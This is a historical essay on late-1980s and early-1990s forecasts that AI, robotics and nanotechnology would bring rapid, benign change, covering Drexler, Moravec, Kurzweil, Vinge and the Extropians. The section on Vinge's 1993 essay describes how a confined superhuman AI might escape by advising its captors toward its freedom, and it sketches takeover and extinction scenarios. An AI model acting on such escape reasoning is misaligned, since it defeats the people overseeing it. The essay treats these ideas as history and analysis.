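# The early-1990s expectation that AI, robotics and nanotechnology would together bring rapid and benign change

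## What was expected around 1990, and by whom

In the late 1980s and early 1990s a small group of engineers, computer scientists and science-fiction writers, most of them in the United States, expected artificial intelligence, robotics and nanotechnology to transform human life within a few decades. Many of them also expected the change to be good, ending scarcity, most disease and perhaps death. The best known were Eric Drexler, an engineer who proposed building products molecule by molecule; Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University; Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines and speech-recognition software; and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction. The philosopher Max More and a friend who wrote as T.O. Morrow started a related movement, the Extropians, with a magazine in 1988.

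Their forecasts differed. Vinge listed human extinction among the possible outcomes, while Kurzweil, in his 1990 book, foresaw gradual change with no sudden break. They had in common mainly a way of reasoning about time, which began with computer chips.

### The technical ideas

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period of time. The standard example is Moore's law, which is an observed pattern in one industry rather than a law of physics. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he forecast that it would double every two years instead.

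If computing power doubles every 22 months, it doubles about 10.9 times in 20 years (240 months ÷ 22), which makes computers about 1,900 times as powerful. Someone who mistook the first doubling for linear growth, with the same amount added every 22 months, would expect them to become only about 12 times as powerful.

Forecasters could also work backwards from the gap between brain and computer to a date. If the human brain has a thousand times the power of the best current computer, computers need ten doublings to match it, which takes about 18 years. If the gap is ten billion, they need 33 doublings, or about 61 years. A ten-million-fold error in the estimate of the brain's power therefore moves the date by only 43 years, which helps to explain why people who disagreed widely about neurons could still expect the event within a lifetime. The calculation covers only hardware, not the time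 needed to write the software.

Molecular nanotechnology was Drexler's proposal to build products by using programmable machines to place molecules precisely. The central device was the assembler. *Lexicon of Terms*, a copy of a glossary from the Extropians' institute, likens it to a computer-driven machine shop that works on molecules. An assembler could in principle build copies of itself, so the number of assemblers could grow exponentially. Uploading meant copying a human mind into a computer by reproducing the workings of its brain. In an e-mailed glossary, More (2001) wrote that uploading was desirable because it would make it easier to upgrade one's intelligence and would provide a backup in case of accident.

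### From von Neumann's remark to Vinge's singularity

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x, which has no value there. The first known use of the word for the human future comes from a conversation with John von Neumann, a founder of game theory and of modern computer design. His friend and fellow mathematician Ulam (1958) recalled it in an obituary, *John von Neumann*. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

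Ulam did not date the conversation, and because he paraphrased it, it is unclear which of the two men chose the word. Whoever did probably meant it in something close to its mathematical sense. On the next page Ulam described von Neumann's way of forecasting politics as "a sort of analytic continuation", which is a technique for extending a function beyond the region where it is known. A function cannot be extended in this way to an essential singularity. On that reading the remark, which does not mention thinking machines, was about the limits of prediction. It was not cheerful either. Ulam placed it directly after von Neumann's worry that humanity might stop valuing abstract science, and he added that von Neumann had wrongly thought a calamity soon after the Second World War extremely likely.

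I. J. Good was a British statistician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined such a machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The argument holds only if each round of improvement is large enough to produce the next, and it fails if design problems get harder faster than the designers get cleverer.

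Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected it to come more from brain science than from faster chips. Much of his paper is a theory of how groups of neurons hold memory and meaning, because he believed that a designer would have to understand more about the brain, human thought or both. In a quotation on organism.earth, he claims that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But he thought it would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) quotes this condition in full.

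Vinge applied the mathematicians' term "singularity" to the machine Good had described. In a 2001 interview, excerpted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry for *Singularity*, he recalled first using the term on a scientific panel in 1982. In the January 1983 issue of the magazine *Omni*, he published a piece of about 900 words arguing that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a turning point that nobody could see beyond, which he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". As evidence, he said that science-fiction authors could no longer extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future. An author who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to put a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible. Vinge did not promise in this passage that the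 new world would be a good one.

Von Neumann seemed to Vinge to have meant ordinary progress that grows too fast to follow. Vinge himself held that "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" and that without it there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. He used the term for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence and earlier ways of predicting the future stop working.

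Other people soon used the word "Singularity" more loosely. In a story in the magazine *Analog* in April 1989, Marc Stiegler used it for a time when technology changes so quickly that trying to keep up overwhelms everyone, which is closer to von Neumann's sense. By spring 1994 the word was familiar enough for the magazine *Science Fiction Eye* to mock people who talked excitedly about the Singularity and dismissed genetic engineering as obsolete. Kurzweil used it in later work, above all *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), for a future period of change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. It is anachronistic to read that sense into his 1990 book.

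### The works that carried the expectation

Most of what people now remember of the expectation appeared within seven years:

- **1986.** Drexler's *Engines of Creation* introduced assemblers to general readers. It also described automated engineering, in which computers turn a broad specification into a detailed design with little or no human help.
- **1988.** Moravec's *Mind Children* forecast machines with human-level intelligence, then robots that leave humans behind, and discussed uploading as a way for people to keep up.
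- **1988.** The first issue of *Extropy* came out in August or September in an edition of 50 copies, according to *The Extropian Creed*, an essay by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. An e-mail list followed in 1991.
- **1990.** Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* surveyed the history and prospects of AI.
- **1992.** Drexler's *Nanosystems* gave the technical case for molecular manufacturing, with calculations in place of scenarios.
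- **1993.** Vinge read the essay on the Singularity at a symposium on 30 and 31 March that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter.

Several of these people read, reviewed and published one another. The contents list in Reboil's *Extropy* shows a review of *Mind Children* in the second issue, and both a review of *Nanosystems* and an article by Moravec in the tenth. Drexler took part in a forum on automated police and defence systems in the twelfth. Vinge's essay cites Drexler and Moravec, and uses Moravec's estimate of when computers would match the brain. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because they were partly drawing on the same few estimates.

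### The word "singularitarian"

Mark Plus, a contributor to *Extropy*, coined "singularitarian" in 1991 as a name for people who held such views. The magazine ran columns of new words in its seventh, eighth and ninth issues, and Plus supplied many of the words. The term most likely first appeared in one of those columns, since More says that most of the words in the Extropian glossary first appeared in *Extropy*.

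Writers now credit Plus with defining a singularitarian as "one who believes the concept of a Singularity", but this wording may be a paraphrase. It comes from the glossary preserved as *Lexicon of Terms*. When More updated an earlier version in December 2001, "singularitarian" was among the obvious terms still to be added, so the entry was written at least ten years after the word was coined. There is little doubt that the word broadly meant a person who thought a singularity would come.

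In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young American writer on AI who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence that year, changed the meaning of "singularitarian". Yudkowsky's *The Singularitarian Principles* defines a singularitarian as someone who thinks the creation of greater-than-human intelligence is desirable and works to bring it about. He later explained on the Alignment Forum that Plus "didn't do much with" the word and handed over ownership on request, and that the new definition was meant "to involve activism". Not everyone adopted this definition. Kurzweil's 2005 book has a chapter titled "Ich bin ein Singularitarian", and LessWrong's *Singularitarianism* notes that other people apply the word to anyone who predicts a singularity.

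Vinge was a singularitarian in the 1991 sense of the word, but the label fits him badly in the 2000 sense, which includes a judgement he did not make, that the singularity is desirable.

### Three separate claims

The expectation combined three separate claims. The first is that change would take decades rather than centuries, and perhaps much less once machines did the inventing. The second is convergence, meaning that AI, robotics and nanotechnology would speed each other up and so arrive together. The third is that the outcome would be benign. Speed does not imply convergence, because AI could advance quickly while molecular manufacturing stalled. Neither speed nor convergence implies a good outcome, and fast change leaves less time to correct a bad one.

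Von Neumann's remark was only about the speed of change. Good proposed a mechanism for that speed and expressed a conditional hope that the change would be benign. Writers from 1986 to 1993 fall into the following groups.

| | Fast? | Together? | Benign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler (1986, 1992) | Yes, once assemblers exist | Yes: AI would speed the design of molecular machines, which would in turn make better computers | Only with precautions |
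| Moravec (1988) | Yes: computing power for human-level AI by about 2010 | Yes for AI and robots, less clearly for nanotechnology | Yes in Moravec's eyes, though machines would leave humans behind |
| Kurzweil (1990) | Exponential in computing, gradual in society | Hardly: the subject is machine intelligence | Mostly, with people directing it |
| Vinge (1993) | Yes: superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, then a runaway | Not required: any one of several routes would be enough | Open: extinction is one possibility |
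| Extropians (from 1988) | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a principle of action |

Only the Extropian row has a plain yes for all three claims, and even the Extropians' confidence had limits. The *Lexicon of Terms* defines "Rapture Of The Future" as the naive belief that technology will solve every conceivable problem. Speed was the most widely supported claim. The convergence claim came mainly from Drexler, Moravec and the Extropians, who included it in their definition of the Singularity. More's glossary credits the idea of the Singularity to Vinge but describes it as an enormous acceleration of humanity's "self-guided evolutionary development", driven by nanotechnology, neuroscience, AI and perhaps uploading. Vinge's own definition does not require this combination of technologies.

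That list also differs from the later standard one, "genetics, nanotechnology, robotics". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, popularized that grouping when he used it in *Wired* magazine in April 2000 to warn against all three. Kurzweil then built a chapter of the 2005 book around it.

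## Vinge: superhuman intelligence within thirty years, for good or ill

According to *Vision 21*, NASA's record of the proceedings, the organizers of the March 1993 symposium wanted to stimulate the interdisciplinary thinking that space exploration would need over the next thousand years. Vinge and Moravec were two of the four keynote speakers. Vinge told the audience that the human era would end much sooner than that. He expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and he subtitled his essay "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era".

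### Four routes and a date

Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might come about:

- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network "wakes up", together with its users, as a single superhuman entity.
- The links between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

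Vinge took the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since any one of them would be enough. But the four routes are not independent, because a halt in hardware progress would set them all back. The first three need better computer hardware, and Vinge added in notes written in 2003, printed in the annotated *Technological Singularity* (2013), that the fourth needs it indirectly.

Vinge also based his date on hardware, extending the steady growth in computing power described in Moravec's *Mind Children*. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already spent thirty years promising success within the next thirty. So that his own deadline could not keep moving, Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He still thought this range reasonable in 2003, and at the end of 2026 four years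 of it remain.

Nobody knew how powerful the brain was, so estimates of how far computers had to go varied widely. Vinge reported on a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992, titled "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks". He noted that people who attended a workshop with that title were unlikely to doubt that machines could think. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, and that computers might therefore be ten billion times too weak.

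Steady doubling would close even that gap in time, but Vinge concluded that in this case the Singularity might never come. He thought chips would eventually become too complex for people to design without much more capable automation, so the doubling could not continue indefinitely without the machines it was supposed to make possible.

He also expected the software to be difficult, with many false starts, so he thought self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. His forecast therefore left little room for delay. If hardware matched the brain only in 2032, at the late end of the workshop's range, his forecast period would already have ended.

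### Why it would be fast and hard to stop

Vinge argued by analogy with evolution that change would be rapid. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, because each solution has to be tried in the real world. People can test solutions in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would, he argued, differ from people as radically as people differ from other animals. They would also set off Good's intelligence explosion, with each round taking less time than the one before. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come in the next century.

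Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman intelligence might surprise even the researchers responsible. He imagined one of them protesting that all the previous models had been catatonic and that the team had only been adjusting some parameters. He did expect some warning. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs until "true technological unemployment" arrived, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever sooner. He thought ideas that once took decades to spread now took about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age.

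Vinge did not think anyone could prevent the Singularity if it was technically possible. He argued that every advance in automation gives its owner an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so banning such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thought progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it".

The argument is persuasive for a country acting alone. It is weakest in the case Vinge stressed, because governments that all feared the same outcome would share an interest in preventing it. They could act on that interest only if they could check one another's compliance. Vinge did not discuss inspection or treaties in the essay.

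In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. People could plan for a soft takeoff and experiment as it went along. He thought competition might also produce the most frightening kind of hard takeoff, through an arms race between two states with secret projects. The equivalent of decades of espionage might then take place in the last few hours, and people might hand over all control and judgement to machines pursuing some very destructive goal.

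### How bad it could be

Good had hoped for a machine docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge replied that such a machine would be no more humanity's tool "than humans are the tools of rabbits or robins or chimpanzees". He took more seriously the proposal in Drexler's *Engines of Creation* that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers, then examine the results and use them safely.

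Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly, so that five years of the prisoner's thought take less than three minutes of the captors' time. Vinge had little doubt that, if the captors listened to the prisoner's advice, the prisoner would eventually find advice that led to freedom. The thought experiment assumes that the captors want to act on what they hear, but a machine that nobody listened to would be useless, although safer.

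The other method was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, and that competitors would therefore prefer the more dangerous kind. He made the same claim about rivalry in his argument against bans, so a reader who rejects that argument has reason to doubt this one too.

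Vinge still found Asimov's dream "a wonderful one". A willing servant with a thousand times its owner's abilities could satisfy every safe wish and have 99.9% of its time left over. People would live in a universe they never really understood, but "filled with benevolent gods".

Vinge thought the new era could be "pretty bad" if nobody could prevent or confine the Singularity. Humanity might become physically extinct, and he cited Drexler's remark that governments with nanotechnology might decide they no longer needed citizens. But he thought extinction might not be the most frightening outcome, and asked readers to consider the many ways people treat animals. A superhuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, as components in devices or in larger minds, and these might be the closest things left to human beings. Some might do nothing except process signals. Others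 might be very like people, but with a single-minded dedication that "would put them in a mental hospital in our era".

Vinge could offer only one principle against this, the "Meta-Golden Rule", which he remembered hearing from Good and which says to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. He called it wonderful and paradoxical, and said that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what a superior being would gain by following it. He never found where Good had written it. *Technological Singularity* (1993), a shortened version of the essay, omits both the rule and the passage about benevolent gods, which makes it somewhat darker than the version presented at the symposium.

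### Intelligence amplification

Vinge believed that nobody could stop the Singularity, but that people could still influence it because they had "the freedom to establish initial conditions". He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can start, though it was hard to know which small push would help. This led him to intelligence amplification, which means using computers, networks and interfaces to raise human intelligence instead of building a separate machine mind.

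Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would probably be much easier than pure AI. Evolution has already solved the hardest problems in humans, so adding to a working mind should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then building one. He also thought this was already happening, though its developers mostly didn't recognize it. He guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

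Many of Vinge's suggested projects were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, hoping this would encourage research on such partnerships, just as computer chess had encouraged AI research. He proposed software that let users guide a program's decisions instead of just receiving its answers, and tools that made a group of colleagues more effective than its members. He thought the Internet was progressing fastest and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". When he reread Good's 1965 paper for his 2003 notes, he found that Good had already proposed mixed chess teams and a partnership of people and machines as a step towards the ultraintelligent machine.

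Direct links to the brain were further off. Vinge thought a connection carrying only 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke victims who otherwise had to communicate through menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but surgeons would have to place a huge number of electrodes very precisely, and researchers did not yet know enough about the fine structure of vision. Adding such a channel without giving up an existing one would be harder still. He suggested experiments with animal embryos, whose brains might grow around the electrodes.

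Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, since people would take part in the change instead of watching it. By the end of his survey he was sure only that it might give people more options. One of the essay's informal reviewers had pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that people have evolved over millions of years to see competition as deadly, and an amplified person would still see it that way. A mind built from scratch might be kinder than one "based on fang and talon", as he put it in the shortened version. He offered no evidence that it would be, and his own account of why competitors would build machines without safe rules suggests that it would not.

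### The best that people could ask for

In the last part of the essay, Vinge imagined that people could have the Singularity as they wanted it. They would ask to become their own successors, so that memory of their origins would temper any injustice. Those who chose to stay unaltered would be treated kindly, and perhaps even made to seem "masters of godlike slaves". People could live as long as the universe lasted.

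Vinge saw a problem even with immortality. A mind that never grows cannot really live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop". If it does grow, it will eventually become so large that it may have little fellow-feeling with the person it once was, even though it would contain everything that person had been. With immortality, as with superhuman intelligence, it is therefore unclear whether the original person survives.

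To explain the difficulty, Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhumanity. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind running very fast, like the prisoner in the house. Strong superhumanity is a different kind of mind, which speed alone does not produce. A dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years would probably never reach a human insight. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows. They could copy and merge pieces of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem.

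This is why he concluded that the new era would not fit "the classical frame of good and evil". That frame, he said, assumes isolated and unchanging minds with only narrow channels between them. We ordinarily make moral judgements by considering who harmed whom, and who gained at whose expense. If two minds merge and then separate into three, it is unclear who the parties are, or whether anyone has died. Minds in the new world could truly know one another, but that world also looks much like Vinge's worst case, in which larger minds use human-like minds as parts. He still expected some ethical rules to survive, perhaps including one that separates self from others according to how much information flows between them.

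The argument works better for the minds that merge than for the people who do not. Anyone who stayed unaltered would still be a separate and lasting person whom others could help or kill. Vinge himself applied an ordinary moral standard to such people when he asked for their "benign treatment", and by that standard human extinction would be as bad then as it is now.

Three years later he wrote a gentler version for a British science-fiction convention, which he also attached to his replies in a 1998 debate. The essay compares superhuman minds to bacteria and business corporations. Bacteria exchange genes across very different types, so a losing strain often contributes to a later solution. Corporations compete too, but their knowledge and most of their people survive a defeat. If superhuman minds had equally loose boundaries, Vinge suggested, competition among them might be a form of sharing,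 in a world that "need not be a cruel world". He chose these models over the comparison with animals, which he had used in the darkest pages of his 1993 paper. But he gave little reason to expect that people outside the network would be treated as kindly.

### Signs that no singularity was coming

Vinge also described what would happen if he was wrong. In the early 2000s, hardware improvement would begin to level off because designers could not automate enough of their own work. Computers would be very powerful and superb at signal processing, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. The biologist Gunther Stent had predicted a future like this in 1969, but he acknowledged that superhuman intelligence would overturn his prediction.

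By 1998 Vinge had come to see software as the more likely obstacle, and in the notes of 2003 he called it the strongest argument against the Singularity. He expressed it in a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which states that the greatest possible effectiveness of software grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the hardware's power. If that power doubled every two years, the maximum effectiveness would rise by the same fixed amount every two years, so exponential progress in chips would bring only linear progress in what computers can do. Vinge admitted that he had no way of measuring effectiveness, so the law cannot be tested as it stands.

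Vinge would bet against the Singularity if programmers kept specifying every step of large systems and those systems kept failing, but he would bet on it if programmers turned to unpredictable methods borrowed from biology. If they did, he wrote in 1998, the most powerful systems in ten or fifteen years might be easiest to describe the way we describe animals.

Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, turned these hints into a full scenario for a talk at the Long Now Foundation. In its opening period, which he called the "Age of Failed Dreams", large software projects fail so badly that money can't hide it. Customers stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law ends even though no physical limit has been reached. Research that depends on new computers then stagnates too, and in 2040 elderly enthusiasts in retirement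 homes are still asking where the Singularity is.

Molecular assemblers also do not appear in this scenario, because designing them requires something like AI. Vinge had already agreed in 1998 that nanotechnology without superhuman intelligence would not cause a singularity, since the design problems would become too complex for people. He therefore thought that superhuman intelligence, in machines or in some other form, had to come first, rather than that the technologies would simply speed one another up.

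The larger change in 2007 was in how Vinge judged a future without the Singularity, which he had described in 1993 as a golden age. He now set out three versions. In one, the nuclear powers return to threatening each other with total destruction, and a war ends civilization in an afternoon. In another, a smaller population lives peacefully and well for thousands of years, much as Stent had imagined. In the last, which he called the Wheel of Time, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers. He found this much more plausible than the golden age, and warned that the worst collapse could kill everyone. The Long Now Foundation (2007) summarized his main concern as humanity running only one, perilously narrow experiment on Earth. He proposed self-sufficient settlements in space as the remedy.

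Vinge continued to call the Singularity "the most likely non-catastrophic outcome" for the near future. He was comparing it with nuclear war and collapse, not promising that it would go well. In notes for an earlier lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, he had made the same judgement and immediately added that the Singularity itself could be catastrophic.

### The 1998 dispute over prediction

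In 1993 Vinge claimed that at the Singularity "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future". In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson, then at the University of California, Berkeley, invited 34 people to comment publicly on the idea, and thirteen did, as he recounts in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Vinge answered them, and an open discussion followed on the Extropians' e-mail list from 6 to 20 September. Good, Drexler and Moravec were among those invited who did not comment.

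Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that machines could ever reach human level. Most of these commentators accepted that machines could, but disputed his claim that an opaque wall hides what would follow. Hanson objected to the claim that people would understand superhuman minds no better than goldfish understand people. He argued that goldfish fail because they seem to have no abstract thought. Since people can think abstractly and have a growing science of minds in general, they should be able to grasp at least the outline of a greater mind, even if slowly.

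The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that superhuman machines would still face the laws of physics, such as the apparent impossibility of signalling faster than light, and mathematical limits on what any computer can work out efficiently. He added that prediction requires only a reason to think some outcomes more likely than others, not certainty. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expected economic reasoning to apply wherever several independent minds competed. He also thought that the first superhuman minds might keep their makers' values, which would give forecasters a basis for predictions.

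Bostrom also argued that if nobody can know anything about the world after the Singularity, nobody has a reason to prefer one way of starting it to another. Yet Vinge had urged people to use their freedom over the initial conditions, and that advice makes sense only if some of the consequences are foreseeable.

Vinge largely conceded, saying that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson and that Nielsen had given good examples of goals that would remain out of reach. He restated his position as the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if progress continued for a few more years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". His intuition still favoured the stronger version, but he increasingly found a more modest one plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but would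 draw on enormously better unconscious processing. Such a creature would seem like a human being with extraordinary intuition. He also agreed that people should speculate about such minds, and said that in a soft takeoff doing so would be "a matter of life and death".

Hanson accepted the softer claim but questioned the timing. In a post of 7 September 1998, he wrote that most thoughtful people would grant that intelligence far beyond the human, and a world hard to imagine, might come within a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that the machines would arrive within decades and transform the world within a few years after that. In support, Vinge had only repeated the analogy with faster and faster simulation. Hanson took this to mean that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. He objected that progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years while human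 brains ran no faster. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress.

These facts show that processor speed alone does not set the pace, but they leave open what would happen once machines could replace the researchers, which had not occurred in either period. Max More made the more practical objection that even a very fast mind would have to wait for experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organizations, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Vinge still thought the transition would be extremely fast, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be "ever so much safer". Hanson's model of economic growth, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), pointed to a possible shift to much faster growth in roughly a century and a half.

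## Kurzweil: steady exponential progress that people direct and join

Vinge wrote mainly about what would happen once machines surpassed people. Kurzweil's *The Age of Intelligent Machines* (1990) is mainly about the decades before that, which it treats as a continuation of ordinary technical and commercial history. Kurzweil had a practical reason to study them. In *The Power of Ideas*, the prologue to his 2005 book, he recalled realizing in the 1970s that most inventions fail because the timing is wrong, not because engineers can't get them to work. He began modeling improvements in processors, memory and communications so he could design products for the computers that would exist when the products went on sale.

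### Thinking machines by small steps

In the 1990 book, exponential growth in the amount of computing that a dollar buys drives progress. Methods that are too slow or too expensive in one decade become cheap enough to sell in the next. Kurzweil expected AI software to improve step by step as well, without sudden breakthroughs, so thinking machines would arrive so gradually that few people would notice.

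One of his examples was a telephone that would combine speech recognition, automatic translation and speech synthesis, so an English speaker could talk to a French speaker. He thought it would bring the world's economies and societies closer together, though "our ability to misunderstand each other will remain undisturbed". *Trying to Make Computers More Like Humans*, an October 1990 review in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted this joke with approval and called the speculative last chapter the best part of the book. But the reviewer found the book "orderly" without being organized, and complained that Kurzweil said that programs worked without showing how.

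That complaint also matters for the forecast. The reviewer compared Deep Thought, a chess computer that examined a million positions a second, with the grandmaster Richard Réti, who said he looked only one move ahead, at the right one. Cheaper computing would let a machine examine more positions, but whether it would also give the machine anything like Réti's judgement depended on how the software worked, which the reviewer could not find in the book.

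Kurzweil expected the results to be good, partly because earlier automation had turned out well. Machines had eliminated many jobs, yet total employment and incomes had risen. He thought education would let workers move from the tasks that machines took over to new ones. He also thought that knowledge-based economies favour open societies, because people invent more when they can exchange information freely. A government that restricted information would therefore hold back its own economy.

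These arguments are reasonable for the transition but weak for the period after it. Displaced workers could find new jobs because people could still do many things that machines could not. A government needs free citizens for growth only while citizens do the inventing. Neither condition is secure once machines match human intelligence, which is where the book ends.

Kurzweil thought that computers could favour freedom, but he warned that a state could also use them for total control of its population. He expected the outcome to depend on who held the machines, so his optimism in 1990 was conditional on politics as well as technology.

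He did not try to describe life after machines had caught up with humans, because he found it hard to look beyond such a transforming event. His later summaries of the ending differ. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Singularity*, a talk that the website Edge published, recalled predicting that machines would match human intelligence between 2020 and 2050. In the prologue to his 2005 book, he described machine intelligence becoming indistinguishable from human intelligence, but in the first chapter he described machines "greatly exceeding" it. The first chapter's version is closest to what he believed by 2005.

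### From a trend to a law

During the 1990s Kurzweil collected data on information technologies and developed the law of accelerating returns, which he presented in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). According to this law, technological progress, above all in computing, is exponential because each advance helps to produce the next. For example, engineers drew the first computers on paper, but they now use computers to design new ones, and in a few days can produce a system that would once have been too complex to attempt.

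Moore's law covers only chips, and Kurzweil accepted that chipmakers would run into physical limits around 2020. But he argued that exponential growth in computing power had begun before the chip. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors had each sustained it until engineers could no longer improve them, and then the next technology took over. Chips were the fifth, and he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

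The 2005 book has a mathematical appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. Its simplest model has two quantities, computing power V and knowledge W of how to build computers. The argument has three steps:

1. Computing power is proportional to knowledge, so V = aW, where a is a constant.
2. Computers help to produce knowledge, so knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power: dW/dt = bV.
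3. Combining the two gives dW/dt = abW. A quantity that grows in proportion to its own size grows exponentially, so W = W₀e^(abt), where W₀ is the knowledge at the start. V grows in the same way.

The appendix calls the first step conservative, because independent innovations usually multiply one another's effects. If a better circuit doubles a computer's speed and a better program doubles it again, the computer runs four times as fast. In a statement for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), Kurzweil made the same point about technology in general.

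But a less conservative first step changes the kind of growth as well as its speed. Moravec explored this in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If computing power grows with the square of knowledge, each doubling of knowledge takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, so knowledge in the equation reaches infinity on a definite date. Any exponent above 1 has the same result, while any exponent below 1 makes growth slower than exponential because each doubling takes longer than the last.

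Steady exponential growth therefore requires the power to be exactly 1. Kurzweil needed that case because he insisted that growth would stay finite and that he meant "singularity" as a metaphor. The algebra gives no reason to prefer it, so support for the law has to come from the historical data. The derivation mainly shows what a feedback between tools and knowledge could produce.

### Growth in the rate of growth

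Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, added a second level of growth. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it, so the rate of exponential growth increases. He pointed out that the computer industry grew from a handful of projects in the 1940s to revenues of more than a trillion dollars by 2005. In the model, if investment grows as e^(kt), the equation becomes dW/dt = abe^(kt)W. Its solution is an exponential inside an exponential, W = W₀exp[(ab/k)(e^(kt) − 1)].

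Suppose, for example, that computing power doubles every two years. Over 30 years it doubles 15 times, which makes computers about 33,000 times as powerful. If the number of doublings per decade also doubles, from 5 in the first decade to 10 in the second and 20 in the third, computing power doubles 35 times and computers become about 34 billion times as powerful. The two forecasts are the same for the first 10 years but differ by a factor of about a million after 30.

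Kurzweil's own later figures provide a rough check. In 2005 he said the power of information technologies, including the computing that a dollar buys, was doubling about every year and that the rate was rising. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he calculated that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as it had in 2005, after inflation. That is one doubling every 16 months over 18 years, the pace he now gives. Doubling every year would have produced an increase of about 262,000 times.

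The same book says a dollar buys 1.6 trillion times as much computing as in 1959. Together the two figures imply a doubling about every 20 months before 2005. So his numbers show growth speeding up, but only slightly, and in 2024 it was still slower than the pace he had claimed in 2005.

Kurzweil (2001) made a bolder claim about technology as a whole in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, predicting that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate when he wrote. He reached this figure by assuming that the rate of progress doubles every decade. If each decade is counted at its final rate, the first brings 20 years of progress, the second 40 and the tenth 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly within each decade, the total is about 14,800. By either method, the twenty-first century brings about a thousand times as much progress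 as the twentieth.

*Escape velocity*, the Long Now Foundation's summary of a talk Kurzweil gave in 2005, reports that he expected as much change in the next hundred years as in the last 20,000. This is a far smaller claim than 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000, because progress was much slower in most of those years. He estimated that the whole twentieth century produced only about 20 years of progress at the 2000 rate. He expected the world to make that much progress again by 2014, and again in the seven years after that.

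For the law to hold, the first 14 years of the new century would have to match the progress of the twentieth century, which produced the aeroplane, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. They may have done so in the amount of computing, but it is hard to think of a broader measure by which they did.

### Where the software would come from

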